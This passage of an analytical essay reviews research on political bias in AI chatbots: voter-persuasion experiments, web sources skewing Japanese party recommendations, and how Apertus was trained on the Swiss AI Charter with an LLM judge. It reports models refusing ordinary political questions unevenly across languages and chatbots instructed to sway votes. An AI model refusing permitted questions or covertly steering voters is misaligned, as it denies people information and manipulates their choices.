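Combining the results across the propositions, which the paper does not do, gives a more precise estimate. If the left-wing votes are yes on the minimum wage and rent control and no on tougher penalties, the precision-weighted average shift to the left is −0.1 points, with an interval from −7.1 to 6.9. A general shift of ten points in either direction is therefore unlikely, but a shift of five points is still possible, and that is larger than the margin by which Proposition 32 lost (51% to 49%). The average could also hide slants in opposite directions on different issues.

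Both groups used the same official text, so the experiment tests only whether a chatbot changes votes more than the guide does. If the guide's arguments influenced both groups equally, no difference would appear. A general chatbot that answers from its training data or the open web could affect votes quite differently. Participants also reported their votes about four weeks after the main session, and a small influence could have faded by then.

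### Chatbots that changed people's views

A 2025 experiment suggested that general chatbots shift opinions even when people only want information. In the first version of *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 Americans about policy proposals. Before answering some questions, participants spent at least three minutes with a model that had scored as extreme on the topic. This made them 5 percentage points more likely to agree with the model's position. However, the median response time was 16 seconds without a chatbot and 225 seconds with one, so extra time to think could explain part of the difference.

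The 2026 revision, with 1,523 new participants and newer models, overturns that finding. Aldahoul and colleagues assigned people to models that leaned conservative or liberal on the topic, and varied the models' instructions. When the models were told only to stay on topic and behave naturally, participants shifted −0.2 points towards the models' side, and the interval excluded the smallest effect the researchers had considered meaningful. Telling the models to argue for a side raised the effect by 10.6 points. Models told to present both sides had no detectable effect compared with no conversation.

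The transcripts suggest why the uninstructed models had so little influence. Only half of their conversations ended on the side that matched their measured position, compared with 60% for the models instructed to argue. A lean that appears in a questionnaire audit may not come up when somebody asks for information.

The best-known persuasion experiments used chatbots explicitly instructed to argue for a side. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had Americans talk to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point preference scale, as Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian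 Magazine.

Those figures are points on a preference scale, not shares of voters. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The share choosing Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher after a conversation with the pro-Harris model than after one with the pro-Trump model (interval 1.8 to 4.4). In Canada's 2025 election, the corresponding effects were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre. The effect for Poilievre was 6.9 points smaller when the model was told to avoid facts and evidence.

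The closest parallel to BallotBot is a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, with about 500 participants, according to Scientific American. Opinions moved by roughly 10 to 14 points, more than for the presidential candidates, perhaps because voters have weaker views on an unfamiliar measure. BallotBot's measures were on more familiar subjects. Lin and colleagues also compared models that argued for opposite sides and asked for opinions immediately afterwards, which made their experiment far more likely to find a difference than BallotBot's. Their participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the results may not carry over to ordinary use.

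A chatbot built to be neutral can also affect voters when the comparison group chooses its own sources. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment in which 2,474 voters in California and Texas used either an AI guide based on Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, or whatever source they preferred. The AI group reported a stronger intention to vote and chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences. If that closer match came from better information, some votes may have changed without any slant in the chatbot. Neither a shift in votes nor a null result like BallotBot's is therefore enough to establish whether a chatbot is biased.

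### When the chatbot chooses its sources

BallotBot had one source, which the state had compiled with arguments from both sides, whereas a chatbot with web search relies on whatever sources it can open. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) argue that this reliance distorted voting advice before Japan's Lower House election of February 2026.

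The researchers asked five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to recommend one of 11 parties to 36,300 invented voters. The profiles varied in gender and region, and nearly all included a left- or right-wing position on one of 12 issues. When a profile included no position, no model recommended the Japanese Communist Party in more than 7.3% of its replies. When the voter opposed amending the constitution, the probability of a Communist recommendation rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Two other parties, Reiwa and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on that issue. Four more powerful models showed the same pattern in March.

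Miyazaki and Hall trace this to the Communist Party's website, which is fully open and includes the party newspaper, *Akahata*. Japan's major news outlets block AI crawlers over copyright concerns, according to Shorenstein APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*. The party's site was among the most cited sources, and models often labelled *Akahata* as news when the researchers asked them to sort web pages into news and public relations.

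The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Miyazaki and Hall did not vary the sources at random. Citations are also an incomplete record of the sources a model used, and Gemini almost never included a link. The explanation does not fully fit the differences between models either. GPT-5 Mini relied most on party websites, but the largest effects of opposing the constitutional amendment came from the two versions of Grok, which cited national newspapers more than any other kind of source. The models may also have learned in training to associate opposing the amendment with the Communists.

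One comparison changed the sources but kept the model the same. When Grok could search posts on X as well as the web, it recommended the Communist Party less often, by 1.0 percentage point, and Reiwa more often, by 1.9 points. Both changes were small compared with the effect of a single policy position, but Grok could read the Communist Party's website in both versions. A direct test would block that site for half of the voter profiles and compare the recommendations.

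## The Swiss AI Charter and the dispute over neutrality

At the end of their 2024 paper, Stammbach and colleagues describe three ways a model could handle political questions. It could refuse to answer anything that might shape political beliefs. It could always give a broad overview of the issue. Or it could openly write from one political position, as long as the company discloses that position or users can choose it. The researchers do not recommend one over the others, and all three have drawbacks.

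Refusal leaves voters without information, and models refuse unevenly. In Barmettler's referendum test, Gemini refused 98% of the time in German but 54% in Romansh. With the full official text instead of the summary, the rate fell to 13%. Grok refused more often with the longer texts, declining at least half of those questions in French and about a quarter in German. The test asked models to vote, which is a stronger request than asking for information, so refusals may be rarer in ordinary use. Still, whether citizens get an answer could depend on the language they speak.

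An overview avoids this problem, but someone has to decide which parties to include. Stammbach and colleagues included only parties that operate within the constitution, and they left open whether a model should repeat the views of extremist parties without a disclaimer. Giving each view equal space can also mislead when the dispute is about facts, for example when a summary presents a false statistic as one view among several.

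A declared leaning is useful only if it is accurate. No single label would have described the models in Barmettler's study well, because their lean changed between the questionnaire and the referendums. Users who can choose a model's leaning may pick their own, which Rozado warns could create echo chambers and deepen polarisation. Stammbach and colleagues also reject echo chambers, although their party-specific training is one way to build models with a chosen leaning.

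### Training Apertus on controversial topics

The Swiss AI Initiative chose something close to the broad overview for Apertus, a model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained the model to follow the Swiss AI Charter on controversial topics. The charter has eleven articles on subjects such as accuracy, preventing harm and collective decision-making.

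Three clauses deal most directly with neutrality. Under clause 3.7, the model should "avoid taking sides too soon". Clause 3.8 distinguishes "defending fundamental rights" from "taking contested partisan positions". Clause 7.4 calls for neutral information, "with facts separated from advocacy".

This wording leaves a lot to interpretation. "Too soon" implies that the model may take a side eventually, and people often disagree about whether a position is partisan or a matter of fundamental rights. Barmettler's test included the 2021 referendum in which Swiss voters narrowly approved a ban on face coverings in public. Both sides could cite clause 3.8, since many opponents saw the ban as a violation of religious freedom and many supporters saw the full veil as a violation of women's rights.

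The contributions statement in Appendix A of the Apertus technical report lists Ash among the project advisors and not under post-training, which covers this work. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do cite the 2024 paper by Stammbach, Ash and their co-authors when they explain why controversial topics need separate treatment.

They found those topics by having Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rate training prompts from 0 to 3 for how much the answer would depend on a person's ideology. "What is the capital of France?" is a 0, "How can communities reduce crime rates?" is a 2, and a question about the most ethical approach to income inequality is a 3. The ratings matched human labels 73% of the time. The boundary is not obvious to people either, since the volunteers agreed unanimously on only 52% of items.

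The final set had 72,698 controversial prompts, including some from two other collections. Not all of them are political questions. One published example is a request to flood online forums with misleading claims about vaccines, which a model can learn to refuse without learning anything about political balance.

Five open models from the Llama and Qwen families then wrote candidate answers. They were instructed to stay in character as either an invented persona with its own background and worldview or a persona based on the charter. An earlier version of Apertus wrote ten more answers to each prompt.

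Qwen3-32B also served as the LLM judge. Its prompt contained the full charter and asked for a score from 1 to 9, without any reasoning. Instead of taking the single number the judge would print, Hernández-Cano and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. If the judge puts probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on scores of 6, 7 and 8, the answer gets:

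(0.2 × 6) + (0.5 × 7) + (0.3 × 8) = 1.2 + 3.5 + 2.4 = 7.1

If the probabilities for 6 and 8 were swapped, the average would be 6.9. The most likely score is 7 in both cases, so the difference appears in the average but would not appear in the printed score. The judge then compared the five highest-scoring answers in pairs to refine their order.

The training method, quantile reward policy optimisation, uses ranks rather than the scores themselves. An answer's rank is the share of Apertus's own ten answers that score no higher. If the answer with 7.1 matches or beats eight of the ten, its rank is 0.8. The training loss is zero when the answer's probability has changed by this factor:

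new probability / old probability = exp(rank/β) / (β × (exp(1/β) − 1))

Here β controls how far the model may move from its starting point, and it averaged about 0.03. At that value, an answer with a rank of 1 should become 33 times as likely. An answer with a rank of 0.9 should become only 1.2 times as likely, and one with a rank of 0.8, 24 times less likely. Real training does not reach these targets exactly, but it clearly favours answers at the very top of the ranking. A small but consistent political preference in the judge could therefore have a large effect.

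Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested whether the judge could recognise bad answers, but they did not test it for political preferences. They had Qwen3-32B make good answers worse step by step, with factual errors, contradictions and typing mistakes that were deliberately hard to miss. This does not show whether the judge would mark down a fluent, accurate answer that mentions only one side's arguments. It might not, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found LLMs poor at predicting whether people would see an answer as biased. The same model also sorted the prompts and wrote some of the answers, so no other part of the process was likely to catch what it missed.

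### What Swiss residents agreed to

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also surveyed Swiss residents about the charter. They recruited 163 people through Prolific and an ETH laboratory, and about 88% passed a basic attention check. Participants read each article and said how far chatbots should follow it. Excluding neutral answers, the reported average agreement was 97.3%, although the eleven published rates average 96.4%. With neutral answers included, about 91% of responses were favourable.

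That is strong support, but few people would oppose principles such as accuracy and respect. An SP voter and an SVP voter can both want neutral information and still disagree about whether a summary of an immigration proposal is neutral. The participants judged only the principles, so the survey does not measure whether Apertus's answers are balanced.

Participants also had to rate each article as a whole. Article 7 has eight clauses, so someone who wanted neutral information but disliked the clause on gradual change had to cover both with one rating. When participants ranked the articles by importance, they placed verified facts and sound reasoning first and Article 7 near the bottom.

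The evaluations of Apertus by Hernández-Cano and colleagues cover knowledge, reasoning, translation and safety, but not political leaning. Barmettler's questionnaire study tested 66 models, but none was Swiss, so it did not include Apertus.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared 39 models for the German public sector, including both versions of Apertus. In one test, models had to give the positions of 64 German parties on a total of 4,788 points. The best models got 67% right, and neither version of Apertus made the top ten, where the lowest score was 60%. Another test measured how favourably models wrote about values in the German constitution. The smaller Apertus had the highest score on one of the two measures and was in the top ten on the other. A model can support constitutional values such as freedom and still lean left or right, so this result does not show whether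 Apertus has a party-political slant.

Because the training code and data are public, researchers could train a version of Apertus without the charter step and ask both versions the same political questions. Comparing their answers would isolate the charter's effect, which is hard to do with a closed commercial model.

### Should a model be neutral?

Rozado argues that developers should make models factually accurate and keep them from taking sides on most lawful questions of value that divide the population. Part of the concern is that if nearly all chatbots lean the same way, even if their opinions aren't wrong, public debate may lose some of its variety and people may split into those who treat chatbots as authorities and those who dismiss them as tools of manipulation.

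This proposal works best where facts and values are easy to separate. On the minimum wage, a chatbot can report estimates of job losses and leave voters to decide whether higher pay is worth the risk. But it still has to choose which effects to mention, and an answer that opens with job losses reads differently from one that opens with poverty. "Lawful" is also an awkward boundary, because many political disputes, such as the one over the face-covering ban, are about what the law should be.

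President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on 23 July 2025, directs US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma, which is itself a contested political judgement. It also allows developers to build in ideological judgements if users ask for them or can readily find out about them. A developer could therefore comply by disclosing a model's leaning, much as in Stammbach and colleagues' third option.

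Hagendorff (2025) takes the opposite view in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, arguing that critics of the left lean are in effect criticising alignment itself. Training a model to be harmless means teaching it to avoid discrimination, exclusion and hate speech, priorities that the left emphasises. Developers' guidelines do not give comparable weight to loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives. Training a model to be honest means following the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. Hagendorff cites research in which pushing models to be more truthful also moved them left.

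I think this shows that alignment involves value judgements, but not that a left lean is inevitable. Honesty about climate science does not determine how high a carbon tax should be. Expert opinion also sometimes favours the right, as with economists' widespread scepticism about rent control. Avoiding harm does not always favour the left either. Many opponents of abortion object to it because they believe it kills a child, so a rule against harm cannot settle that dispute until someone decides whether a fetus counts as a person who can be harmed.

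Hagendorff also cites average differences between left-wing and right-wing people and governments, such as in openness to new ideas, military spending and life expectancy. Even if all these correlations hold, they are weak evidence of whether a particular left-wing proposal is better than the alternative.

The evidence from existing models is mixed. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play scenarios from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven leaned left, with scores between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.8, which was not significantly different from zero. Grok looks like a counterexample, but Hagendorff could reply that it is less harmless or less honest than the others. He could reply in the same way to Rozado's point that further training can move a model to the right.

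Barmettler's referendum results are harder to reconcile with the idea that a left lean is inevitable, even given the doubts about memory and answer format. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested also moved to the Republican side when the asker was conservative, without retraining. Alignment seems to make models give left-leaning answers under common test conditions rather than give them a fixed lean.

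Hagendorff also claims that real neutrality would amount to moral relativism or indifference to harm. But a civil servant who explains a ballot measure without recommending a vote does so because the job requires it, and may still think one side is right. A chatbot could follow a similar rule on ballot measures and still refuse to help someone discriminate against job applicants.

### Political preferences in the charter

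The charter takes roughly this middle course, combining neutrality on partisan questions with a commitment to fundamental rights. However, some other clauses favour particular ways of doing politics. The model should prefer consensus to winner-take-all outcomes (7.1), local and decentralised solutions (7.5), and steady steps over abrupt or radical change (7.6). These preferences are familiar in Swiss politics, but Swiss parties disagree about how far to follow them.

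On equal educational opportunities, for example, clause 7.5 fits the FDP's answer that schools are the cantons' responsibility better than the SP's support for more state action. Clause 7.6 could also put the left at a disadvantage, because left-wing parties are more supportive of change in referendums. Article 9, under which the model should consider ecological effects across several generations, may instead favor the left.

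The overall effect depends on how the LLM judge weighs these clauses against the neutrality clauses, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report scores by clause. But their judge prompt is public, so anyone could test whether one side scores higher when answers from an SP and an SVP perspective are equally well written.

The Swiss AI Initiative plans to revise the charter with wider public participation. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) suggests how such a revision could record disagreement. Using Denmark as an example, it proposes marking each provision of an AI constitution as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision is deliberately left open until someone deploys or interprets the constitution.

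A contested provision would have a main text and at least one minority text of equal standing, with a record of who supports each and why. To justify a minority text, a disagreement must concern values rather than facts, persist after informed discussion, and be shared by a group rather than a few individuals. In the Swiss charter, clause 7.6 could keep its preference for steady steps and gain a minority text under which urgent problems can justify abrupt change. A model could present both views, use the main text by default, or leave the decision to a human.

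This would make the charter's politics easier to see, but a main text that serves as the default still gives one side an advantage. Beltoft and colleagues have tested the procedure only in a simulation, without training a model. In it, 1,000 citizens propose and challenge provisions, and a committee of 50 decides. Developers hold half the seats and are all assumed to act in good faith. With up to 55% of citizens trying to insert harmful provisions, the harmful share of the document stayed at a tenth or less in at least 95% of runs.

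That result depends heavily on the well-meaning developers. When at least three quarters of the citizens were bad actors using a mix of tactics, the typical document had no harmful provisions if developers held 75% of the seats, but almost all of its provisions were harmful if they held 25%. The simulation also labels every provision in advance as harmful or not, which makes mistakes easy to count, but nobody can label a preference for consensus or gradual change that way.
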